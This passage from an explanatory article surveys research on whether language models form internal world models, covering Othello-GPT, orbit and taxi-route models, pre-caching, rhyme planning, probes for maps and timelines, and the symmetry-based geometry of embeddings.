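where M is the mass of the sun. Take GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values in Liu's simulations, and a planet that has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the same circular orbit. According to Liu and colleagues, transformers that received a long list of past positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while transformers that received only the most recent positions came to represent forces.

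This explains much of the failure, but it doesn't show that next-token training finds such laws by itself. The researchers removed the coordinate tokens and restricted the context because they already knew that motion is continuous and depends on the recent past. A language model needs a long context, because the first page of a letter may matter on the tenth. The researchers' task was also easier, since the simulated orbits they describe all have the same GM (the gravitational constant times the sun's mass), while Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, which a model can't work out from two positions.

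*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) gives a more general reason why a good predictor may miss a rule. Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds of 1,024 randomly connected places, with actions such as "left" and "right" that undo each other. If "left" leads from place 2 to place 1, then "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They left 5 per cent of the moves out of the training data and checked whether a model could infer them.

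When the training sequences showed the place reached after each move, the models learned all the moves in the data but inferred the missing ones no better than chance. The researchers then hid the intermediate places, so that a model had to predict where two moves in a row would lead. Accuracy on the missing moves rose to an average of 96 per cent for three kinds of rule, including this one. Hiding the places forces a model to combine moves that it could otherwise learn as separate facts.

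Othello-GPT receives moves but never the board, while the orbit model receives every position, which may partly explain why their results differ. But hiding the state is not enough to make a model represent it accurately. The taxi models received only directions after the start and destination, and all three did poorly on the compression test.

Even with the change in training, the models did not learn that repeating some actions three, four or five times leads back to the start, and they had little success applying rules repeatedly. A transformer trained on pairs of moves inferred 95 per cent of the missing moves that followed directly from the data, but only 49 per cent of those that required inferring another missing move first. Training on sequences of four moves raised the second figure to 95 per cent.

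Detkov and Thomson found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned language models on sentences about renamed people. The models almost never identified who was whose grandparent after training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but did so 73 per cent of the time after training on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both sentences imply that Vera is Dana's grandparent, so a model's inferences can depend on how a text is worded.

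### What each test counts as a world model

| Test | What a model must do to pass | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next token | Predict a next step that the rules allow | Othello-GPT and the taxi models pass |
| Probe | Have activations from which a probe can read the state | Othello-GPT and the taxi models pass |
| Intervention | Change its predictions to fit an edited state | Othello-GPT passes |
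| Compression and distinction | Treat sequences alike exactly when they lead to the same state | Othello-GPT passes after random games and fails after championship games; the taxi models fail at least one part |
| Inductive bias probe | Extend a little new data according to the state | The Othello and orbit models fail |

The verdicts differ partly because the studies test different abilities. A network can represent the board and use it to choose moves, as Othello-GPT does, without using it to extend arbitrary labels to new cases. A taxi model's activations can reveal the current intersection even if the model gives different directions depending on which route led there. The intervention is the most relevant test of whether a network tracks the structure of a thing, because it checks whether the network uses what it represents. It doesn't check whether the network has learned the rules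 in a form it could use for another task, which is closer to what a physicist means by understanding gravity.

What a model represents also depends on its training data. In random games of Othello, any legal move can come next, so a good predictor has to keep track of nearly the whole board. Champions avoid most legal moves, and taxis on the shortest route never double back, so a model can predict these moves and routes well with shortcuts that work only in ordinary situations. Most text resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because people choose what is worth writing down. If the comparison holds, a language model should track the world better where people have described many different situations, including unusual ones, than where they describe the same few repeatedly.

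## Whether next-token training keeps only what the next token needs

In the earlier example, a letter mentions on its first page that the ice has melted. The next few words may be about the writer's health, and a model could predict them just as well without representing the lake. If training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, nothing seems to teach it to store information about the ice for page ten, where someone sets out across the water. Attention would still let the model reread page one at that point, but the model would have to wait until then to work out everything that follows from the melted ice.

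Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor can do without it. Networks do learn such features. For example, Othello-GPT represents discs that don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues wanted to know which part of the training signal produces these features.

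### How later tokens train earlier positions

The optimiser lowers the summed loss over all the positions in a text. When the model predicts a word on page ten, attention reads numbers that the model computed on page one, so the loss on page ten depends partly on what the model stored there. Rofin and colleagues pick one position and one layer, and split the training signal into three parts:

∇L = ∇L_direct + ∇L_pre-cached + ∇L_shared

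Here ∇L lists how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. At the word "melted", direct learning rewards the activations for helping to predict the next word. Pre-caching rewards them for holding information that later positions read through attention. Circuit sharing happens without rewarding these activations, because the model uses the same weights at every position. Whatever the weights learn to compute elsewhere, they also compute at "melted", whether or not it is useful there.

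The researchers separate the parts by computing the signal twice, the second time blocking everything that would pass through the chosen activations. The direct part is what the block removes from the signal for the next token, and the pre-cached part is what it removes from the signal for later tokens. The shared part is the signal that remains with the block in place.

They checked the idea on a task they call Majority. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the next ten repeat whichever token was most frequent. After

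A C A B A C B A C A

the answer is A, which occurs five times. During the first ten tokens the running leader is useless, because the next token is random whatever the count. It becomes useful only after the tenth. Small transformers represented the leader from early on anyway, mostly through circuit sharing: the attention that finds the winner at position 12 also runs at position 5, where it finds the leader so far.

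Rofin and colleagues then blocked both routes. To block pre-caching, they used Wu, Morris and Levine's myopic training, which doesn't adjust the computation at one position to reduce the loss at later ones. To block circuit sharing, they used one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. The running leader was hardest to read from the early activations when both blocks were in place, and removing either one made it easier.

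In a harder version, the answer is the token that most often came right after an A. For the sequence above it is C, which follows A three times, while B follows it once. A transformer can solve this in two layers by first marking every token that follows an A and then counting the marked tokens. The mark never helps predict the immediate next token, so training can favour it only as pre-caching. Accuracy was 99 per cent with ordinary training and 76 per cent with myopic training.

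### Squares that don't matter yet

In Othello, a disc that has no effect on the next move may matter three moves later. Rofin and colleagues trained a smaller version of Othello-GPT and counted a square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes decoded useful squares more accurately than useless ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, in arbitrary units, for how much each part of the signal contributed to the representation of the squares.

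| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The worry about next-token training is partly right. Direct learning contributes nothing measurable to the network's knowledge of the useless squares, and the network learns them less well. It still learns them, mainly because the weights that track a square when it matters also track it when it doesn't. The weaker learning helps explain why the Othello model that Vafa and colleagues tested tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves. The numbers come from a single training run and 16 central squares, and they vary a good deal from one point in the game to another.

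### How much ordinary text depends on preparation

For language, the evidence on pre-caching is mixed. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts it with the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, that a model computes only what helps with the next token and the same information is also useful at later positions.

They first showed that transformers can learn to prepare for later outputs. In an artificial task, the network occasionally had to output the sum of the sines of the last ten inputs, which is easy only if it has computed each sine as the input arrived. The network did this even when just 1 per cent of outputs required the sum. Each sine could be used in only ten outputs, so about 90 per cent of them (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) were never needed. The network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero.

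On real text the benefit was small. A version of GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Most of the gain from context therefore did not depend on training the model to prepare for later tokens.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger difference in tiny transformers trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 when they blocked pre-caching and 2.53 when they didn't. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, blocking pre-caching cut the typical probability of the correct token by more than half. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations still did about as well on the models with pre-caching blocked, so simple syntax doesn't require it. A feature representing how far into the story a passage comes did depend on pre-caching.

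The gap of 0.76 in a tiny model is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.12 in GPT-2, especially as Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The tiny models trained for only 1,000 steps, so the myopic ones may have been slower to learn. Another possible explanation is that children's stories repeat names often. Transformers commonly copy a name by finding its last occurrence and retrieving what followed, which requires the same kind of mark as the harder Majority task. Both experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, and in GPT-2 the myopic model started slightly ahead but fell further behind as the text went on. We therefore can't infer much from either experiment about a ten-page letter.

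### Look-ahead in Gemma

Researchers can often decode words that a language model has not yet written from its current activations. Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching accounts for this in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They couldn't retrain it, so they deleted one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

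Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

If deleting a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and later ones by 0.3 and 0.1, then Q is 2. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, so nearly all its influence was on the next token. A feature for class and method definitions in code had a Q of about 13,700.

They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked which of the 14,565 features it relied on. Features with a high Q contributed less than features with a low Q. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that look-ahead in language models comes from similarity in what neighbouring predictions require rather than from implicit planning.

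### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line, though they had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word in this way made the line end with it 70 per cent of the time. The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because their tools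 missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

This is compatible with the Gemma result, despite the apparent contradiction. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, and the linear map in Gemma reached at most five tokens ahead. The map was also trained on ordinary text, where a few features that matter only in verse would barely affect a correlation across 14,565 features. The Anthropic result does rule out the general conclusion that look-ahead never comes from planning.

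Model size probably matters too. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the rhyme experiment on four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B. Adding a word's feature at the line break made the model begin the next line with that word 703 times out of 720, but didn't change the rhyme. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The small models don't seem to keep a plan at the line break, though Jacopin treats this as a limit on the Anthropic finding rather than a refutation of it.

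Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a mechanism that would explain such failures. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger ones, features that detect the approaching end of a line direct attention to the end of the previous line and retrieve its rhyme sound. The model can then rhyme without choosing a word in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes it both to produce a particular later word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits that word, which they call backward planning. When they changed the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line, the largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the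 original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

Other groups disagree about how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering changed both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found that within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model held clearly more information about the rhyme at the line break than at later positions. A probe can't show that the model uses this information, but the result fits the view that such planning appears as models get larger.

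A simpler case shows how next-token training can directly reward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because "accountant" comes after it. To predict the article, the model has to choose the noun first. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly predicted "an" in more than 80 per cent of such cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found that deleting the features for the coming noun made models that had been right do worse on "an", and that strengthening those features improved models that had been wrong.

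People who write verse choose words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can better predict the words before it. Training could reinforce a "rabbit" feature at the line break partly because it helps predict "like", three words before the rhyme, although this is still pre-caching. In the "accountant" case, the feature helps predict the very next token. Looking ahead therefore conflicts less with next-token prediction than the worry implies. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a chat assistant whose training didn't end with next-token prediction, so its rhymes alone can't show that next-token training produces plans.

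### A route that training gives away

In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan used a path-finding problem to describe how next-token training can fail to teach a model to plan. Five corridors lead out of a hall, each through its own chain of rooms, and one ends at the exit. The model gets a shuffled list of which rooms connect and the name of the exit, and must write out the route. Only the first room is hard to choose, because the model has to trace the route back from the exit to find it. After that, each room has only one onward connection.

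During training, the model is given the correct preceding tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts the second room, it already has the first and can look up the connection. Once it has learned this shortcut, predicting the later rooms no longer trains it to trace corridors. It then has to learn the entire search from predicting the first room, which is a single token. A model that never learns the search picks the right corridor a fifth of the time, and otherwise follows a wrong one to the end, getting every connection along it right.

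Planning would lower a model's loss here by log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits per route, so an ideal predictor would plan. But small adjustments to the weights may never produce a model that plans. Whether a model needs to plan can also depend on the order of the text. If the same route is written backwards, from the exit to the hall, the model needs only lookups.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing also weakens the pressure on a model to plan in ordinary language. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" becomes easy to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may increase that pressure.

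### Predicting more than one token

One remedy is to make the model predict several future tokens at once. The training loss becomes

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

where L_k is the loss on the token k steps ahead. The model makes the extra predictions with additional layers, which engineers remove after training, and it still writes one token at a time.

On an artificial street network, Zhong and colleagues compared pairs of internal states where the next token differed but the token after it was the same. After ordinary training, such pairs were no more similar than random pairs (a difference of −0.005 on a scale where identical states score 1). After training to predict the next two tokens, they were more similar than random pairs, by 0.214.

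Predicting further ahead had a cost. With four tokens, the share of probability on legal moves fell from 0.998 to 0.989, because the model gave a little more weight to jumps that would lead to the right place if the street existed. The penalty that Zhong's group added to counter this is a form of latent prediction, because it makes the model predict its own later activations:

‖ĥ_(n,k) − h_(n+k−1)‖²

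where ĥ is the state the model predicts and h is the state it reaches after processing the actual tokens in between. A second penalty keeps ĥ close to the vector of the token it should predict. Legal moves then received 0.994. LeCun has long argued for predicting future states in an internal space instead of predicting raw observations, although here the model still predicts tokens as well.

On taxi routes through Manhattan, where 1 is again a perfect score, the gains were modest:

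| Training | Valid routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.993 | 0.108 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Eight tokens | 0.995 | 0.114 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Eight tokens and latent prediction | 0.998 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

The best model still mostly failed to treat different routes to the same intersection alike. Vafa and colleagues' model, trained on random walks with ordinary next-token prediction, scored much higher on both tests, so the choice of training routes seems to matter more for these failures than the number of tokens the model predicts. Zhong and colleagues tested their method only on street networks and other graphs, so it may work differently on ordinary text, where nobody can list the states a model should treat as the same.

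## Whether the maps found inside models come from the world or from the text

Ordinary text describes cities and historical figures, and researchers can look up the cities' coordinates and the figures' dates of death. They can therefore check whether a language model's activations contain a map or a timeline, much as they checked Othello-GPT for a board. Such a map might reflect how the places are arranged, or only which words people tend to write near each other.

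### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, along with two smaller sets of places and three sets of dated items. They ran each name through the Llama 2 models, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict its coordinates or date from those activations. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

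| Names | R² | Error | Error on excluded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the US | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

For each name, the error is the share of other names that the probe puts closer to the correct position than the name itself, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any names from one country, state, borough, century, decade or year, then tested it on those names.

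They did this to check whether the probe itself had learned the map. If the activations showed only which country a place is in, the probe could learn to output a latitude of 64 degrees north for anything in Finland and 0 degrees for anything in Kenya. It would then place every Finnish lake in the middle of Finland.

When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data, the probe did worse but still much better than chance. It generally put the country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the model represents space, because the activations could also contain features for larger regions that cross borders.

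*World Properties without World Models* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. It repeats the tests with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. These vectors predicted much of what the language models' activations predicted. The language models' advantage was mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and was much smaller in ordering them within a country or century. When each vector stood for a specific Wikipedia entry, so that places with the same name had different vectors, static embeddings matched one of the smaller language models on coordinates and another on years of death.

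If a probe can read coordinates from a model, that is no evidence that the model has anything beyond word associations. But those associations might still carry information about where places are.

### A map of the night sky

The night sky looks like the inside of a sphere, unlike maps of countries, which are usually flat. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects, made up of the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulas and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what is near it in the sky, such as "the closest constellation to X is". None of the sentences mentioned coordinates.

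They then reduced the activations at each layer to their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They fitted a linear map from only the top four or eight components to the objects' true positions on a sphere. To test it, they left out one object at a time, fitted the map on the rest and predicted the missing object's position.

In six of the seven models, this explained a maximum of between 65 and 85 per cent of the variance in position, depending on the model, and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. A random guess would typically be 90 degrees off. Most constellations have a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so a typical prediction lands in or near the right constellation.

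The map also seems to be spherical rather than flat. A flat chart has to cut the sky along some line, which puts some neighbouring stars on opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of such a cut in the top eight components.

The map doesn't show the stars' distances from Earth either, although these differ by a factor of about a thousand. This is unsurprising, because the sentences were about which stars appear close together in the sky, and two stars can appear close together even when one is many times farther away.

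The map depends heavily on the sentence given to the model. With generic sentences such as "the temperature of X is", the signal in the top eight components almost vanished. In the top 32 it was weak and faded in later layers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had also chosen sentences about nearness partly because those sentences gave better results. Gurnee and Tegmark, by contrast, found little difference when they asked a model where a place is. But their probes could use all the thousands of numbers in an activation vector, so some information about the sky might remain in components that the night-sky study left out.

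It is also unclear what the models use the map for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering located most of the stars, galaxies and other non-constellation objects to within 1 degree, which is far more precise than the map. One of the seven models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a much weaker map than the others but still located more than 70 per cent of these objects to within 1 degree. Its training used a special format for conversations, but putting the sentences into that format weakened the map further. So a model can give accurate coordinates without a clear map of this kind. The study did not test whether changing the map changes a model's answers.

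### Why seasons would form a circle

Other researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain such shapes with co-occurrence statistics. For two words i and j, they use the measure

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is how often the words appear together and P_i P_j is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 if they meet as often as chance predicts, 1 if they meet three times as often, and −2 if they never meet.

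Suppose M is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones. Neighbours then appear together about 35 per cent more often than by chance, and opposites about 18 per cent less often.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Spring | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Summer | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Autumn | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

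Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, because M depends only on the interval between two seasons. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

A word-embedding model looks for vectors that reproduce this table. If we multiply the vectors for two words entry by entry and add up the results, we should get roughly their value of M. To see how the seasons differ from each other, we first centre the table by subtracting the average of each row, 0.35. The winter row becomes 0.65, −0.05, −0.55, −0.05. The following vectors reproduce the centred table:

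| | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.775 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.775 | −0.224 |
| Summer | −0.775 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.775 | −0.224 |

For winter and summer, the products are −0.60, 0 and 0.05, which add up to the expected −0.55. The first two components place the seasons in the right order on a circle of radius 0.775. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringle crisp.

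The exact numbers don't matter much, because the circle dominates whenever neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones. The first two components, which form the circle, each have a strength (eigenvalue) of 1.2, which is 1 minus the value for opposites. The third has a strength of 0.2, which is 1 plus the value for opposites minus twice the value for neighbours.

For n words spaced evenly around any cycle, Karkada and colleagues prove that the vector of word m is

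√(2/n) × (√λ₁ cos(2πm/n), √λ₁ sin(2πm/n), √λ₂ cos(4πm/n), √λ₂ sin(4πm/n), …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the strengths of the components. The first cosine and sine trace out the circle. Later pairs go around it two or more times and add ripples. (With four seasons, only one component of the second pair is left.) Years don't come back to where they started, so they form an open curve instead. US states should produce components that change slowly from one side of the map to the other.

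Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They found that how often two months appear together does depend mostly on the interval between them. The word embeddings formed the predicted circle for months and curve for years, and so did the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The components for US states matched the theory less closely, partly because states are not evenly spaced.

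The theory also explains why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates. A probe can combine slow and faster waves into an approximately straight line, and each additional wave makes the result more precise. But Karkada and colleagues prove these results only for word embeddings, and merely observe similar shapes in language models.

### The circle without pairs of months

The circle could come entirely from phrases such as "from March to April". To test this, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence values for pairs of months to 0, the value for chance. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they did not change the text. Their test is somewhat gentler than deleting the sentences, which would also have removed links between months and the other words in those sentences.

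The months still formed a circle in the right order. In a vocabulary of 25,000 words, pairs of months make up only 144 of the 625 million word pairs. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can't reproduce the value for every pair, so it keeps patterns that many words share.

Many words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose the entries for pairs of seasons are gone, but four other words have the same pattern as before. "Ski" has an M of 1 with winter, 0.3 with spring and autumn, and −0.2 with summer, and "blossom", "beach" and "harvest" do the same for their own seasons. We can then compare two seasons by multiplying their values for these four words and adding up the results:

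| Seasons compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Same season | 1.22 |
| Neighbours | 0.48 |
| Opposites | −0.22 |

Neighbouring seasons are still more alike than opposite ones, so the circle reappears. If the four words were number words such as "seven", with the same value for every season, all the results would be equal and the seasons would have no order.

Karkada and colleagues found the same with real words. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Their explanation is that the time of year is a latent variable, a quantity that shapes the text although it isn't itself one of the words. They write the probability of word i at time t as

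P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i))

where t_i is the time of year when the word is most common, and g is highest at that time and falls off on either side. If time has no other effect on which words appear together, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K depends only on the interval between the two words' peak times. So the symmetry that the first version of the theory assumed now follows from a common cause.

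A language model can go beyond the table of pairs by using context. A fixed vector for "May" has to cover both the month and the verb, which pulls it off the circle of months. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the sentence "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded from layer to layer.

### Bach's chords and old star guides

Berdnikov and Liokumovich had asked whether word statistics could also explain their sphere. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to answer this in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They define a symmetry as any rearrangement of the words that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. Examples are shifting every month by the same number of places and, for stars, rotating the whole sky.

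They first tried a more complicated symmetry, on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can transpose chords by moving every note up by the same amount, or invert them, which turns major chords into minor ones. If neither change affects how often two chords appear close together, the theory predicts a circle of major chords interleaved with a circle of minor ones.

The assumption held fairly well. When the researchers replaced the values for all pairs that should be equal with their average, the averages accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. The predicted positions of the chords were very close to the actual ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.40 for randomly relabelled chords. The main circle is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show how closely keys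 are related.

For the sky, the symmetry requires that two objects' co-occurrence depend only on the angle between them, and the theory then predicts components called spherical harmonics. The first three are the ordinary coordinates of a point on a sphere. The next five vary faster across the sky, like the third component in the seasons example, and the seven after those vary faster still. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations from the night-sky study and found this order in five of the seven models. In one of them, Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained 49 per cent of the variation in how similar their activations were. When the objects were shuffled, it explained 0.2 per cent.

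This fits the theory but doesn't show that the text had the required statistics. To find text that did, Storan and colleagues took 24 old astronomy books and measured how well the co-occurrence of objects in each book matched their closeness in the sky. Four books passed a significance test. The earliest was *Astronomy for Young Australians*, from 1866, and the latest was *Round the Year with the Stars*, from 1912. The four books together contain 131,000 words and punctuation marks and mention 39 objects often enough to use.

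Word embeddings from these four books placed the objects roughly where they are in the sky. The average cosine similarity with their true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2. The researchers estimate that embeddings from 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, about 4 to 8 million words, would match the model. They find it plausible that the model's training data contained that much.

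The researchers chose the four books for having the statistics they were looking for, so the result shows that some text carries a map of the sky in its word statistics, but not that most astronomy books do. One of the rejected books covers the sky month by month and repeatedly mentions the same famous objects, and its statistics didn't match the sky at all. Neither did those of a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times the size of the four books, partly because names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually mean something else there.

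It also doesn't show that the models got their maps from star guides. The models can output precise coordinates, so their training text presumably included star catalogues too. A direct test would train one model on text without celestial coordinates and another on text without star guides, then check which still forms the sphere.

### A walker on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which researchers controlled both the world and the text about it. They simulated a walker that takes 20 steps on a grid, moving left, right, up or down, and has to end at a fixed point. All routes that end there are equally likely. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next move from the previous moves, without giving them any positions.

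If the walker has to return to the starting point, the probability of each move is

¼ (1 − u Δu / τ)(1 − v Δv / τ)

Here τ is the number of steps remaining. If the walker is x steps to the right of the start and y steps above it, then u = x + y and v = x − y. Δu and Δv are the changes the move would make to u and v, each of them +1 or −1. Suppose that after six steps the walker is three to the right and one up. Then u is 4, v is 2 and τ is 14, and the probabilities for the next move are 37 per cent for left, 28 for down, 20 for up and 15 for right, regardless of the order of the first six moves.

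The transformers learned a simple way to compute the position. Their attention spread almost evenly over the earlier moves, whose vectors were arranged like the points of a compass, with left opposite right and up opposite down. The average of these vectors gives the position divided by the number of steps. For the moves right, right, up, right, right, left, the average is 3/6 to the right and 1/6 up. Together, this average and the logarithm of the number of steps accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations just after attention.

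The researchers also trained transformers on walks with two possible endpoints and on walks with obstacles. The map was nearly the same for most of the networks, although the probabilities of the next move differed. The MLP then shifted the map towards the probabilities for each kind of walk. At three positions between obstacles, the walker can only go up or down, and the probabilities are the same at all three. The networks still represented these positions separately, much as Othello-GPT represents discs that don't affect the next move.

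However, some networks predict well without such a map. The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks, an older design that processes one token at a time, and these predicted the moves equally well. Probes could recover the position from them too, but it was mixed with other information instead of forming a separate map. So how a network represents information depends on its design as well as on the data.

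In the experiment, the moves determine the walker's position exactly, so a network only has to add them up. A model trained on text has a harder task in this respect, because it has to infer a star's position from incomplete descriptions.

### How the sky gets into the statistics

On one reading of these results, the maps come from text and have little to do with the world. The evidence that they come from text is good. Karkada and colleagues can predict the maps' shape from word counts, and static embeddings contain much of the same information. The star guides and Wikipedia describe the same sky, but only the guides' word statistics reflect its shape. If a printer had swapped the names Orion and Scorpius throughout the guides, the embeddings would have put the two constellations in the wrong places.

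But we also have to explain why these words occur together as often as they do. "Ski" appears with "December" because there is more snow in winter. Writers of star guides mention neighbouring stars together because a reader who has found one can use it to find the next. Guides published decades apart agree with each other and with the sky because the stars hardly moved in between. On this second reading, the maps come from the world through the text. Both readings can be true, unless the first is taken to mean that the world didn't shape the statistics.

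This is easy to check for the grid because the researchers built it and know that its layout determines which moves follow which. The networks recovered that layout from the moves alone. For the seasons and the sky, nobody has done the corresponding experiment of changing the world and seeing whether the map changes with it. The case there depends on there being no other good explanation for why the statistics match the sky.

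A regular shape alone doesn't show that something in nature produced it. Bach's chords form a circle because of how composers combined them. A model trained on novels about an invented country could form a map of it, and that map would come from the one the novelist had in mind. Whether a map that matches a real place also refers to that place is a separate question. Even the circle of months has more than one source, since some words may be seasonal because of the weather and others because of holidays or school terms.

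The maps also contain traces of how people describe things. Karkada and colleagues found kinks at the two world wars in the curve for historical years. The kinks arise because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars. In the night-sky study, one of the strongest components separated stars from constellations, a distinction unrelated to an object's position. Constellations that people mention more often also tended to lie slightly closer to the centre of the sphere. Language models are better at placing things in the right country or century than at ordering them within one, which gives some support to Benzon's claim that models learn the world as writers have divided it up.

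Some distortions come from the tokenizer. Gemma splits years into single digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than expected for years a century apart. Its strongest component for US states reflects whether a state's name has two tokens, as "New York" and "West Virginia" do, not where the state is.

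## What tokens hide from a model and what it recovers

The tokenizer also hides how words are spelled, which can lead a model to miscount the r's in "strawberry". People often take such mistakes as evidence that a model doesn't understand what it writes. Whether they are right depends on which mistakes tokens cause, and on how much of the hidden information a model can recover.

### Letters inside a token

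For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the word "crookedly" ends in the tokens "ook" and "edly", according to an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. A person can find the position of the letter d by looking along the word, but the model's token ID numbers don't show the letters. The model has to know that two letters come before "ook", that "ook" has three letters, and that d is the second letter of "edly", and then add 2 + 3 + 2 to get 7.

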